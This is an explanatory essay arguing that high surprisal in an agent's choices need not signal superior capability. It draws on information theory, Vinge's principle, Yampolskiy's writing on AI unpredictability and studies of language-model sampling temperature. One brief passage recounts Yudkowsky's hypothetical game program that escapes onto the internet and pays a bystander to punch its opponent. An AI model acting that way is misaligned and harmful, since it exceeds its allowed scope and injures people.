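# Why high surprisal on an agent's choices need not indicate superior capability

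## What surprisal on an agent's choices measures

Surprisal is a measure from information theory of how improbable an event was under a forecast made beforehand. Linguists compute it for words and neuroscientists for sounds and images, but it works just as well for choices, such as a chess move, a poker bet or a turn in a video game. Someone forecasts how likely the agent is to choose each option, and the less likely the option the agent picks was under that forecast, the higher the surprisal.

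High surprisal on an agent's choices does not by itself show that the agent is more capable than the observer. A much stronger player can surprise you with moves you never considered, but so can an opponent who moves at random, or one of your own strength who learned openings you have never met. Capability here means how well an agent achieves a stated goal in a stated domain, measured by results such as games won. Whether surprisal tracks results is partly an empirical question, but part of the answer follows from the definitions alone.

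### A forecast and a score

The predictor is the person or model that assigns a probability to each choice the agent could make, before the agent makes it. For example, you are the predictor when you guess your opponent's reply in a chess game. The chess model in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* is also a predictor. It computes a probability for each move from the player's Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength in chess) and the move's value relative to the alternatives.

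Surprisal, measured in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the agent's choice. A move has a surprisal of 1 bit if the predictor gave it a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if 1/4, and 10 bits if 1/1,024. A move that the predictor was certain of has a surprisal of 0. If the agent plays a move that the predictor gave zero probability, the surprisal is infinite, so a careful predictor gives every legal move at least a small probability.

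Many researchers call the measure Shannon surprise because it builds on *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948). *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions of surprise, including this one, and shows that one minus the probability ranks single events in the same order as surprisal does. The logarithm is useful for scoring a series of moves, because it turns the product of their probabilities into a sum. Three successive moves with forecasts of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.02 had a joint probability of 0.0028, and their separate surprisals add up to 8.48 bits.

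### One position with four moves

If the predictor gives a position's four legal moves probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, their surprisals are 0.51, 2.32, 3.64 and 5.64 bits. The agent's score is the average of these surprisals, weighted by how often it plays each move. This average is called the expected surprisal, or cross-entropy.

Some of the expected surprisal would survive even perfect forecasting. If the agent rolls a die to choose its move, a predictor who knows about the die still cannot say how it will land. Entropy is the name for this remainder: the expected surprisal when the predictor knows the agent's true choice probabilities. It measures the agent's own randomness. Whatever lies above the entropy comes from wrong probabilities in the forecast, and the name for that part is the forecast gap (in the technical literature, the Kullback-Leibler divergence). So:

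expected surprisal = entropy + forecast gap

The proof takes two lines. Write p(m) for the true probability that the agent plays move m, and q(m) for the predictor's forecast of it. Then, summing over the legal moves,

expected surprisal = −Σ p(m) log₂ q(m)

= −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m) + Σ p(m) log₂ [p(m) / q(m)]

Subtracting Σ p(m) log₂ p(m) from the first line and adding it back gives the second line, which is the entropy plus the forecast gap. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast matches the agent's probabilities on every move, so no predictor's average surprisal can be lower than the entropy.

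*Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) describes the gap as a number of "excess questions". Someone who has to identify each move by asking yes-or-no questions can plan them around the forecast, so that likely moves take few questions and unlikely ones take many. Over long runs of moves, the entropy is the average number of questions per move under the best possible plan. The gap is the average number of extra questions per move when the plan is based on the wrong forecast.

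Here is how five different agents fare against the same forecast, in bits except for the last column.

| How the agent plays | Expected surprisal | Entropy | Forecast gap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first move | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| Exactly at the forecast probabilities | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0 | 2.3 |
| First or second move, evenly | 1.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 2.7 |
| All four moves, evenly | 3.03 | 2 | 1.03 | 8.2 |
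| Always the fourth move | 5.64 | 0 | 5.64 | 50 |

Perplexity is two raised to the expected surprisal, and it roughly corresponds to the number of equally likely options the predictor was choosing among. In a position with four legal moves, a predictor who knew nothing and put 0.25 on every move would score exactly 2 bits, a perplexity of 4. A perplexity above 4, such as 8.2 or 50, means the forecast did worse than this uniform guess.

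Under the know-nothing forecast, which gives each of the four moves equal probability, every agent scores 2 bits, whether it is a world champion, someone rolling dice, or a program that always plays the fourth move. Their entropies differ, but the gap between the forecast and each agent's actual move probabilities exactly makes up the difference, so the score carries no information about any of them.

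It is tempting to think that a random agent must be the most surprising agent there is. That holds for a predictor who knows each agent's true probabilities. The gap is then zero, only the entropy is left, and with four moves the entropy peaks at 2 bits, when the agent plays all of them equally often. Against a mistaken predictor it fails. The forecast fixes one surprisal for each move, and an average of four fixed numbers cannot exceed the largest of them, so the agent with the highest expected surprisal is the one that plays the least likely move every single time. Nothing about this agent is random. It scores 5.64 bits where the evenly random agent scores 3.03, and all 5.64 come from the predictor's error. (In practice nobody hands the analyst the true probabilities, so splitting an observed score into its two parts is a harder problem than the table makes it look.)

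### Why the score belongs to a pair

Surprisal therefore depends on both the agent and the predictor. Suppose the agent that always plays the fourth move gets a new predictor, who has watched it for a while and assigns probability 0.97 to the fourth move and 0.01 to each of the others. The agent's expected surprisal drops from 5.64 bits to 0.04, but it is exactly as good at chess as before.

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, hold that any definition of surprise must allow the same data to surprise two observers to different degrees, or one observer differently at different times. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) likewise defines Shannon surprise relative to the observer's current world model.

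The list of options matters as well. If the predictor lumps the third and fourth moves together as "something else", the lump has a probability of 0.10, and the fourth move carries 3.32 bits. Linguists face a similar choice because they can compute surprisal over phonemes, words or whole phrases, as Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*. The position also matters. When one move is obviously best, a decent predictor will expect it and almost any competent player will play it. This is close to the main principle of *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, that a match on a clear standout move is much less significant than a match among many nearly equal ones. Comparing two agents by surprisal therefore means little unless the same predictor forecast both, over the same kind of options and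 in comparable positions.

### What the formula leaves out

The fourth move has a surprisal of 5.64 bits whether it is a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate or a blunder that gives the queen away for nothing. Surprisal is calculated from the forecast probability alone, so it doesn't measure how good the move is.

Surprisal does not measure the value of a choice, which is the expected result after the choice, such as the probability of winning. Modirshanechi and colleagues use the standard reinforcement learning symbol for a closely related quantity, Q(s, a), the expected reward from taking action a in situation s. Surprisal does not depend on Q. Similarly, Zarcone and colleagues note that in language, surprisal captures how predictable a word is, not how useful or relevant it is. In neuroscience, *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy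 Signals* describes Shannon surprise as invariant to the value of an event.

Surprisal can still be related to the quality of a choice through the forecast. The chess model mentioned above bases its forecast on the values of the moves, so an improbable move under that model is presumably often a poor one, and high surprisal would then hint at weakness. If the predictor is a weak player guessing the moves of a strong one, some of the moves it considers least likely will be excellent. The formula is the same for both predictors, so interpreting the result requires knowing how the forecast was made.

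One definition in the survey by Modirshanechi and colleagues, the unsigned reward prediction error, does use value directly. It is the absolute difference between the reward received and the reward the observer expected. A high score still doesn't imply skill, because the absolute value drops the sign. An opponent who does much better than expected gets the same score as one who does worse by the same amount.

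### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

Surprisal, which measures how improbable an observation was, is easily confused with Bayesian surprise, which measures how far the observation changes the predictor's beliefs. Itti and Baldi define Bayesian surprise as the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior (the predictor's beliefs after the observation) from the prior (the beliefs before it). *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), a paper on autonomous systems, also distinguishes improbability from belief change.

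Two predictors, Ruth and Omar, can share the four-move forecast and still differ in Bayesian surprise. Ruth cannot decide whether her opponent is a club player or a tournament player, but she thinks either kind would play the fourth move 2 percent of the time. When the opponent plays it, her surprisal is 5.64 bits, but her Bayesian surprise is zero because she learns nothing about which kind of player she is facing. Omar is 98 percent sure that the opponent never plays the fourth move, and he gives a 2 percent chance that the opponent always does. His forecast for the fourth move is also 0.02, so his surprisal is also 5.64 bits. But the move makes him certain of the hypothesis he had almost dismissed, so his Bayesian surprise is 5.64 bits as well.

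Itti and Baldi use a situation like Ruth's to argue against simple outlier detection, because an observation can be very improbable under both of two rival hypotheses and so carry hardly any information about which is right. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* gives the general rule that surprisal is the sum of the Bayesian surprise and a remainder, which is how improbable the observation still is after the observer has updated. In Ruth's case the surprisal consists entirely of this remainder, whereas in Omar's it is all Bayesian surprise.

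(Conventions differ here. Modirshanechi and colleagues take the divergence in the opposite direction, of the prior from the posterior, and since the Kullback-Leibler divergence is not symmetric the numbers change. Omar's Bayesian surprise would be infinite on their version, because the move ruled out a hypothesis he believed. They agree on the point that matters, that nobody can work out Bayesian surprise from surprisal alone. One needs the observer's full set of beliefs.)

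Now suppose the opponent plays the fourth move every time the position comes up. Omar expects it from the second time on, so its surprisal for him is zero. Ruth gets 5.64 bits every time, because both of her hypotheses give that move the same probability. If you have had time to learn and the surprisal persists, either the agent is partly random or it follows a pattern that none of your hypotheses covers. Superior skill can produce such a pattern, but so can a style you have never studied or a bug in the opponent's program.

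Surprisal and Bayesian surprise differ most clearly when behaviour is purely random. Zarcone and colleagues retell Itti and Baldi's example of static on a television screen. The first burst of static changes the viewer's beliefs considerably because it suggests that the set is faulty. Further static changes nothing, and the viewer gets bored. Yet each frame is a new random pattern that nobody could have predicted, so the pixel-level surprisal stays high for as long as the static lasts. The agent that plays all four moves with equal probability is like the static. A predictor who learns its habits can reduce the expected surprisal from 3.03 bits to 2 but no lower, while the Bayesian surprise falls towards zero.

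The evidence is mixed on whether people who call something surprising mean that it had high surprisal or high Bayesian surprise. Itti and Baldi tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips and found that 72 percent of gaze shifts went to places with above-average Bayesian surprise. The figure was 84 percent for places that all four viewers of a clip picked at once. Bayesian surprise also predicted gaze 60 percent better than the local entropy of the image did. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* found that average surprisal was a good predictor of how unpredictable listeners rated a sequence, and that Bayesian surprise was a much poorer one, even though the two rose and fell together within a sequence (the correlation was above 0.9). The tasks differ, and another way of computing Bayesian surprise might have done better on the sounds. Neither experiment involved an opponent,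 but a player's report that a move was surprising is still ambiguous between the two quantities.

Bayesian surprise is no better than surprisal as a measure of skill, because it measures how much a choice changes your beliefs about an agent, regardless of whether you now think the agent is more or less capable. A blunder can therefore score as high as a brilliant move.

Surprisal and Bayesian surprise get mixed up in arguments about capability. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, proposes to measure an AI system's unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, and suggests as a simple heuristic that the amount of surprise is proportionate to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. But he wants to capture our inability to predict a smarter system's specific actions, which surprisal measures. A club player facing the world champion at chess knows who is stronger,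 and knows that the champion will make many moves she gave little chance. Those moves barely change what she believes about the champion's strength. Her surprisal is high, but her Bayesian surprise about the champion's strength is close to zero, even though the difference in skill is about as large as chess allows.

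## The view that a smarter agent is harder to predict

Yampolskiy's heuristic, that surprise is proportionate to the difference in intelligence, has its roots in science fiction. The novelist Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, reprints Vinge's account. Vinge adds there that writers face this problem whenever they imagine minds greater than their own. An author can call a character a genius, but she has to think of every clever thing the character does. *What is Vinge's principle?* uses the name Vinge's Law for the claim that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

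### The argument from copying

Deep Blue was the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict its move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well as it did. You don't play that well, so you can't predict all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

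This is a good argument because it requires no assumptions about how the superior agent thinks. It applies to people and programs, and to predictions made by calculation or instinct. It also leaves some things about a superior agent predictable. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves, but they knew it would try to win. As we come to believe a chess program is stronger, we grow more confident that it will win, but less confident about its next move.

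Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turns this into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. His examples are Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-show computer Watson and the game-playing program AlphaZero, whose developers did not know what each would do on a given turn. Someone who writes a mediocre chess program usually can't list its moves in advance either, so these cases illustrate the proof more than they support it. He states the heuristic shortly after the proof and does not derive it separately.

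Others have since repeated the view. Yampolskiy's popular version in Mind Matters, *How Do We Know What Superintelligent AI Will Do?*, repeats both the proof and the heuristic, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reprints the proof word for word. A later page on the website If Anyone Builds It, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, replaces Deep Blue with the chess program Stockfish 17. It drops the claim of proportionality but still says that the smarter the AI, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will succeed. Vatsa (2026), in *The Singularity Paradox*, treats unpredictability almost as a criterion for superintelligence, on the grounds that a system whose behaviour we could predict would not be superintelligent yet. These restatements add new examples but do not measure how surprise varies with the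 difference in ability.

### How much misprediction the proof requires

Being able to predict a move lets you play it only if you can predict it in time. A reader objects in a comment under Arbital's entry that anyone could, in principle, predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its computations by hand. The entry restricts the principle to prediction "without machine aid". A beginner with a copy of the program on her laptop could also predict its moves, and she could play as well as it does by copying them. The argument still holds in that case, but it applies to the beginner and her laptop together.

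The next step is to infer that two players who make the same decisions are equally smart. That is safe if "smart" means capability as measured by results, because players who make the same moves in the same positions get the same results. It is less safe if "smart" means understanding, because the beginner with the laptop still doesn't understand chess.

It follows that someone weaker than the agent must mispredict it at least once. Yampolskiy allows that better-than-random prediction is still possible. The title of a later journal version, listed in the references of *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), refers to the impossibility of accurately predicting "All Actions of a Smarter Agent". The word "all" matters because it limits the claim to predicting every action.

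You can squeeze a number out of the argument, though only a small one. Imagine a copycat who always plays the move that you think the agent is most likely to play. You could play this way yourself, so the copycat's results cannot be better than the best you could achieve. Now let the agent and the copycat each play the same opponent, one who always answers the same moves in the same way. In any game where all your predictions are right, the two make identical moves and get identical results. Any difference between them has to come from games with at least one wrong prediction. Counting a win as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0:

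share of games with a wrong prediction ≥ agent's expected score − your best expected score

Suppose the agent would score 75 percent against this opponent and you could score at most 50 percent. Then at least a quarter of the agent's games must contain a move you failed to predict. If the agent makes 40 moves per game, one wrong prediction in 160 moves is enough. If the agent would win every game and you would lose every game, the widest possible gap, the minimum is one wrong prediction per game, or one in 40 moves. So the guaranteed minimum rises with the gap but stays low. Real players surely mispredict stronger ones far more often than this, but how much more often depends on facts about chess and chess players that the proof doesn't use.

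The proof also doesn't establish how large the surprise is. Suppose you gave one move a probability of 0.51 and another 0.49, and the agent played the second. Your prediction was wrong, and the surprisal was 1.03 bits, compared with 0.97 bits if the agent had played the first.

A smarter agent can be hard to predict even if nothing it does is random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that classical Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, which means knowing all the consequences of what one already knows. Under that assumption, an agent that knows its future actions are rational can also predict which optimal policy it will follow. Real predictors can't work out all the consequences of the rules of chess, so a superior agent can surprise them even if it always plays the same move in the same position. Such an agent's entropy is zero, so all of the expected surprisal is forecast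 gap.

### Whether surprise must grow with the gap

The heuristic is a much stronger claim than the proof's conclusion, and it is not obvious what "the difference in intelligence" refers to. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses Deep Blue as a prime example of narrow AI, a system that outperforms humans in one domain. A single number for the difference in intelligence between Deep Blue and a chess novice would be hard to defend. Read charitably, the heuristic is about the difference in capability within one domain.

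Surprisal can't be proportional to the difference in strength between two players, because equally strong players regularly surprise each other. The difference is also negative when your opponent is weaker than you, and surprisal can't be negative. Using the absolute difference would avoid negative values, but then a grandmaster should find a beginner exactly as surprising as the beginner finds the grandmaster, and high surprisal would no longer indicate which of them is better.

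The view also has a problem at high levels of capability, because a predictor's average surprisal need not keep rising with the agent's skill. Arbital observes that if Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, you can assign each a probability of 5 percent and be sure of being well calibrated. Every move then has a surprisal of 4.32 bits, whoever is playing. A predictor who knows she is outclassed can always use this forecast, so her average surprisal never has to exceed 4.32 bits in such positions, however strong her opponent becomes.

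Between these extremes, a smarter agent can even be easier to predict. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compares Kasparov with a "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak at chess to tell their levels apart and can only guess the best move, so he would make the same forecast for both men in any given position. Any difference in their surprisal then comes entirely from the moves they choose.

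In the earlier position, Mr. G might notice a problem with the obvious move, forecast at 0.70, and play the move forecast at 0.20 instead. Kasparov might look further, find an answer to the problem, and play the obvious move. The grandmaster's surprisal would then be 2.32 bits and the world champion's 0.51. In another position, Kasparov's could just as easily be higher. The copying argument doesn't establish whose surprisal is higher on average over many positions, which would have to be measured from chess data.

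### Games with nothing left to discover

Defenders of Vinge's principle concede that it has an exception. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of tic-tac-toe. Even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, because humans can play tic-tac-toe perfectly too. No agent can play better than that human, so the argument from copying does not apply.

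Surprisal doesn't disappear in such games, however. All nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe lead to a draw if both sides then play correctly. If an opponent picks the opening square at random, the first move has an expected surprisal of at least log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, even for a predictor who knows the game perfectly. This opponent is fairly unpredictable but cannot be better at the game than that predictor.

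The scope of the exception depends on what people know as well as on the rules. Chess, like tic-tac-toe, has fixed and public rules, but nobody can work out all their consequences. According to *What is Vinge's principle?*, any domain in which we keep discovering better strategies over time counts as rich. The scope also depends on whether the agent can act outside the game. Yudkowsky points out that a tic-tac-toe program that could get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch you would have options beyond the nine squares. He also describes a novice facing a powerful chess program, who can't imagine everything it might do on the board but knows it won't tip the board over.

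### From surprise back to superiority

People who treat surprisal as a sign of capability reverse the reasoning so far, which went from superiority to surprise. The proof doesn't support this reversal, because "superior agents sometimes surprise you" doesn't imply that an agent who surprises you is superior. The heuristic comes closer to supporting it, because if surprise really were a fixed multiple of the difference in intelligence, you could calculate the difference from the surprise.

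An agent can be hard to predict without being smarter than the person predicting it, and defenders of the view supply some of the examples. Yudkowsky grants that an AI could search a part of the space of strategies that humans handle badly, and so be unpredictable to us while being "dumber or less competent overall than a human". Yampolskiy quotes this passage and also cites two results from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether a program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour, and Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility holds that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them. Neither result requires the program to be intelligent.

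*Belief in Intelligence* gives a more everyday example, in which a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know and you can't predict which way she will turn at any intersection. She only has to know the streets for this to happen, and needn't be smarter than you. One of the essay's readers adds the example of a thermostat, which keeps the temperature where you set it but switches the heating on and off at times you can't predict, because they depend on the weather and how many people are in the room.

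Surprise can still be evidence of superiority, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. In an invented example, 10 of 100 possible opponents are superior to you and surprise you on 30 percent of their moves, while the other 90 surprise you on 20 percent. A move counts as a surprise if its surprisal exceeds a threshold you fixed in advance. If each opponent makes one move, you can expect 3 surprises from the superior players and 18 from the rest. One surprise from a randomly chosen opponent therefore raises the probability that the opponent is superior from 10 percent to 3/21, or about 14 percent.

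You learn little from the surprise because ordinary opponents produce surprises nearly as often as superior ones do, and there are nine times as many of them. Changing the two rates has very unequal effects:

| Superior opponents surprise you on | Other opponents surprise you on | Probability of superiority after one surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of moves | 20% of moves | 14% |
| 100% of moves | 20% of moves | 36% |
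| 30% of moves | 5% of moves | 40% |
| 30% of moves | 1% of moves | 77% |

Even if superior players surprised you on every move, one surprise would only raise the probability that your opponent is superior to 36 percent. If superior players surprised you on 30 percent of moves, cutting the rate among ordinary opponents from 20 percent to 5 would raise that probability further. Reaching even odds would require ordinary opponents to surprise you on no more than about 3.3 percent of their moves. Strong evidence therefore requires a low rate of surprise among ordinary opponents, and Vinge's principle implies nothing about that rate.

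Watching for longer helps, up to a point. If an opponent surprises you on 12 of 40 moves, the superior group's rate, and the moves are independent, the probability of superiority rises to about 26 percent. After 120 surprises in 400 moves, it is above 99.9 percent. But this assumes that every ordinary opponent surprises you on 20 percent of moves. If 10 of the 90 are erratic and also surprise you on 30 percent of their moves, you can't distinguish them from the 10 superior players by counting surprises, and the probability of superiority will never exceed 50 percent.

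### The reply that nobody meant noise

Defenders of the view can fairly reply that they never meant erratic players. Yampolskiy opens his paper by quoting Yudkowsky's contrast between the creative surprises of an intelligent agent and the noise of a random number generator. Directly before the heuristic, he quotes Yudkowsky again, on the odd balance between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes. That second remark goes back to a 2008 post, which *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises* summarises. In *Futility of Chaos*, Yudkowsky and Grognor likewise reject the idea that human creativity stems from noisy neurons. Read literally, the heuristic is also a way to estimate surprise from the difference in intelligence, so inferring intelligence from surprise reverses it.

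The reply is right about what these writers meant, but the distinction is missing from Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability. He defines it as our inability to predict precisely and consistently what specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives. A noisy system can meet that definition as well as a brilliant one. *FlyAI* (2024) uses nearly the same wording and describes making an AI less predictable by injecting a living fly's responses into its decisions.

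Writers who separate creative surprise from noise use a criterion other than surprise. Grace and Maher, in *Towards Computational Co-Creation in Modding Communities*, a paper on player-made additions to video games, count a contribution as creative if it is both unexpected and valuable. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) requires low uncertainty about outcomes for intelligent action, measured by how uncertain the next state remains once the agent's state and action are known. Yudkowsky's own contrast also depends on outcomes, as does Arbital's example of RandomBlue, an imaginary player that draws its moves at random from your forecast for Deep Blue. An analyst who knows the surprisals of an agent's moves, but not their results or values, therefore cannot tell creative surprise from noise.

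## The view that surprise mostly reflects noise, error or unfamiliarity

Vinge's principle leaves open how often ordinary opponents surprise you. On the view that surprise mostly reflects noise, error or unfamiliarity, they often do, because an agent can become more surprising in several ways that don't improve its results, including some that worsen them.

### Random choice

Take an agent that plays the move the predictor thinks most likely, except on a share e of its turns, when it picks uniformly among all the legal moves. Its expected surprisal is

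(1 − e) × surprisal of the top move + e × average surprisal of all legal moves

On the earlier four-move forecast, an agent with e = 0.2 scores 0.8 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 3.031 = 1.02 bits. That is double the 0.51 bits it would score without noise, even though it still plays the top move on 85 percent of its turns (some random picks land there too). All of the increase comes from entropy, which rises from 0 to 0.85 bits. The forecast gap shrinks from 0.51 bits to 0.17, meaning the forecast describes the noisy agent better, because it already gave some probability to the other moves.

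Noise affects the value of the agent's choices by the same arithmetic. It changes the expected value of a turn by e times the difference between the average legal move and the top move. If the top move wins 60 percent of the time and the average legal move 35 percent, noise at e = 0.2 costs 5 percentage points on that turn. It helps only when the top move is worse than average. *Worse Than Random* gives the example of someone standing in a lava pit, who can expect to gain from running around at random because almost anywhere else is better. Few competent players are in that position. Their surprisal goes up with e anyway, under any forecast that isn't uniform, since the top move is the one with the lowest surprisal. (Some agents randomise on purpose so that opponents can't exploit them, which is a different case.)

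### Error

An agent can make mistakes that aren't random. A chess player who misremembers an opening may make the same mistake every time. Her choice then has zero entropy, but it still surprises a predictor who assumed she knew the opening.

Mistakes tend to be surprising because there are usually more ways to go wrong than right. Suppose that 3 of the 30 legal moves in a position keep a winning advantage. A predictor who expects competent play divides 90 percent of the probability evenly among those three moves and the other 10 percent evenly among the 27 bad ones. Each good move then has a surprisal of 1.74 bits and each bad move 8.08. The difference comes partly from the predictor's confidence in the agent and partly from the number of bad moves. If there were only three bad moves, each would have a surprisal of 4.91 bits.

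*Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) found the same imbalance in arithmetic. In one example, the language model Llama-3.1-8B solves a word problem about how much a girl spent on sports gear. If it writes its most probable number, 20, for the price of her cleats, it reaches the correct total of 115. If it writes 30, it gets 105. Across 100 problems that the model otherwise solved, picking numbers at random at such positions tended to produce errors, because only a narrow set of continuations leads to the right answer.

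Some mistakes are likely. Most beginners fall for certain traps, and a predictor that accounts for this will assign those mistakes low surprisal. Still, the chess models compared in *UniMaia* (2026) predicted lower-rated players less accurately than higher-rated ones.

### Unfamiliar strategies and goals

Yudkowsky calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds, and so can't sharply predict what it will do. Superior intelligence is the classic cause, but the term also covers his example of a less competent AI that searches where people search badly. He suggests that most anecdotes about AI algorithms doing surprising things can be viewed as examples of the latter.

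An opponent who has spent years on one dubious gambit will also surprise you until you have studied it. Studying it removes the surprise but doesn't change how good the gambit is.

An agent's choices can also have high surprisal because the predictor is wrong about its goal. A father playing chess with his young daughter may want the game to last, so he passes up a checkmate and shuffles his king about. A predictor who assumes that he is trying to win will give those moves very little probability. He looks weak if you measure his capability by games won, but he may be excellent if you measure it by how long his daughter stays interested. The surprisal of his moves is the same in both cases, and it mostly reflects the predictor's mistake about what he wanted.

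### Indifference and labels

When several options lead to the same result, as the nine opening squares in tic-tac-toe do under perfect play, the agent has no reason to prefer one, and the predictor has little basis for guessing which one it will take. If the predictor gives each of m such options a probability of 1/m, whichever one the agent takes has a surprisal of log₂ m bits, whether the agent chooses at random or always takes the first option on its list.

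This kind of indifference is hard to tell from ignorance by looking at probabilities. Troshin and colleagues point out that when a language model gives high probability to two answers, both may be acceptable, or the model may be unable to identify the correct one.

Labelling is the extreme case, in which the options differ only in name. Suppose the predictor gives an action probability q and divides it evenly among k equivalent labels. Each label then has probability q/k, and its surprisal is

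−log₂ (q/k) = −log₂ q + log₂ k

Splitting one action into k labels and choosing among them at random adds log₂ k bits whenever the agent takes that action, without changing the action's effects. If an agent always plays the move forecast with probability 0.70 but announces it in one of eight wordings chosen at random, its expected surprisal rises from 0.51 bits to 3.51. That is more than the 3.03 bits of an agent that uses one wording and chooses among all four moves at random.

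Anyone who scores text has to deal with different wordings of the same answer. A program that compares strings of characters could treat "Federal Bureau of Investigation", "the FBI" and "F.B.I." as three different answers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied language models that forecast world events, and used a second language model to judge whether two answers meant the same thing.

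### Raising the temperature of a language model

Language models make it possible to run an experiment that would be difficult with people, which is to add randomness to an agent and leave everything else about it unchanged. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and then a separate procedure draws one. Sampling temperature sets how strongly that draw favours the probable tokens. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the formula. If q(x) is the model's original probability for option x and t is the temperature, the new probability is

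q(x)^(1/t) / Σ q(y)^(1/t)

where the sum runs over all the options. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they were. Lower temperatures concentrate them on the likeliest option, until at 0 the model always takes it, and very high temperatures make all options nearly equal. If a model's own probabilities for the four moves were 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, the effect would be as follows.

| Temperature | How often it plays the top move | Expected surprisal under the original forecast, in bits |
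|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 70% | 1.23 |
| 2 | 49% | 1.93 |
| Very high | 25% | 3.03 |

The model knows exactly as much about the position in every row.

Sarfati and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter model 296 forecasting questions, ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. The average number of distinct answers per question rose from 1.86 to 3.50. Accuracy stayed near 37 percent up to a temperature of about 1.6, then dropped to 33 percent at 2.0. Over most of the range, the model's answers became more varied without becoming more or less accurate.

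Other experiments also found little change in performance at higher temperatures. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.8 increased the entropy of the model Qwen3-4B but produced no statistically significant change in its accuracy on mathematics problems. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions, and the rate of complete recall differed by less than half a percentage point in each of four models.

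Some models deteriorate much sooner. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen models on 50 difficult multiple-choice questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. From 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy, while the other seven lost at most 10. La Rosa didn't measure diversity, but in the six fragile models, the share of outputs that hit the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, and the share of wrong answers did not rise. These models therefore lost accuracy because they more often failed to give an answer, not because they reached new, mistaken conclusions.

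Troshin and colleagues come closest to measuring surprisal in the sense used here, because they used one model to score another's text. They drew 25 solutions per problem from Llama-3.1-8B and measured their perplexity under an older model, Llama-2-7B, treating high perplexity as a sign of incoherent text. With the usual sampling methods, higher temperatures increased variety but reduced accuracy. They then trained a small classifier to identify where a random choice was likely to spoil the answer, and had the model take its most probable token there. At high temperatures, this produced solutions with lower perplexity and higher accuracy than a standard method did. It also achieved a better combination of accuracy and variety, which means that much of the surprisal the classifier removed had no benefit.

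Much of the variety that temperature produces is also superficial. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), a higher temperature mainly changed the format and length of a model's answers, while its ratings stayed largely the same. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 990 ideas from GPT-4o at each of two temperatures and found 22 categories at 1.0 and 23 at 1.5. At 2.0, the text was often too garbled to sort.

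However, a little randomness sometimes helps. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models on programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each temperature. For nearly every question, the success rate had a single peak. If the model's answer at temperature 0 was right, success started at 100 percent and declined from there. If that answer was wrong, success started at zero, so randomness could not lower it, as in the lava pit example. It rose to a maximum at some positive temperature and then fell back towards zero.

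The benefit grows if the model gets several attempts and someone can check them. With a 5 percent chance of success per attempt, 20 independent attempts give a 64 percent chance that at least one is correct, whereas repeating the same wrong answer 20 times gives no chance. I think this gain comes from the randomness and the checking together, because without a way to pick out the correct answer, an attempt chosen at random would still be wrong 19 times in 20.

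Even within a single model, the relationship between entropy and correctness can reverse with sampling temperature. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that Qwen3-4B's correct solutions to easy and medium competition mathematics questions had higher entropy than its wrong ones at low temperatures, but lower entropy at high temperatures. Without knowing the temperature, a reader couldn't tell whether a solution's high entropy made it more or less likely to be correct.

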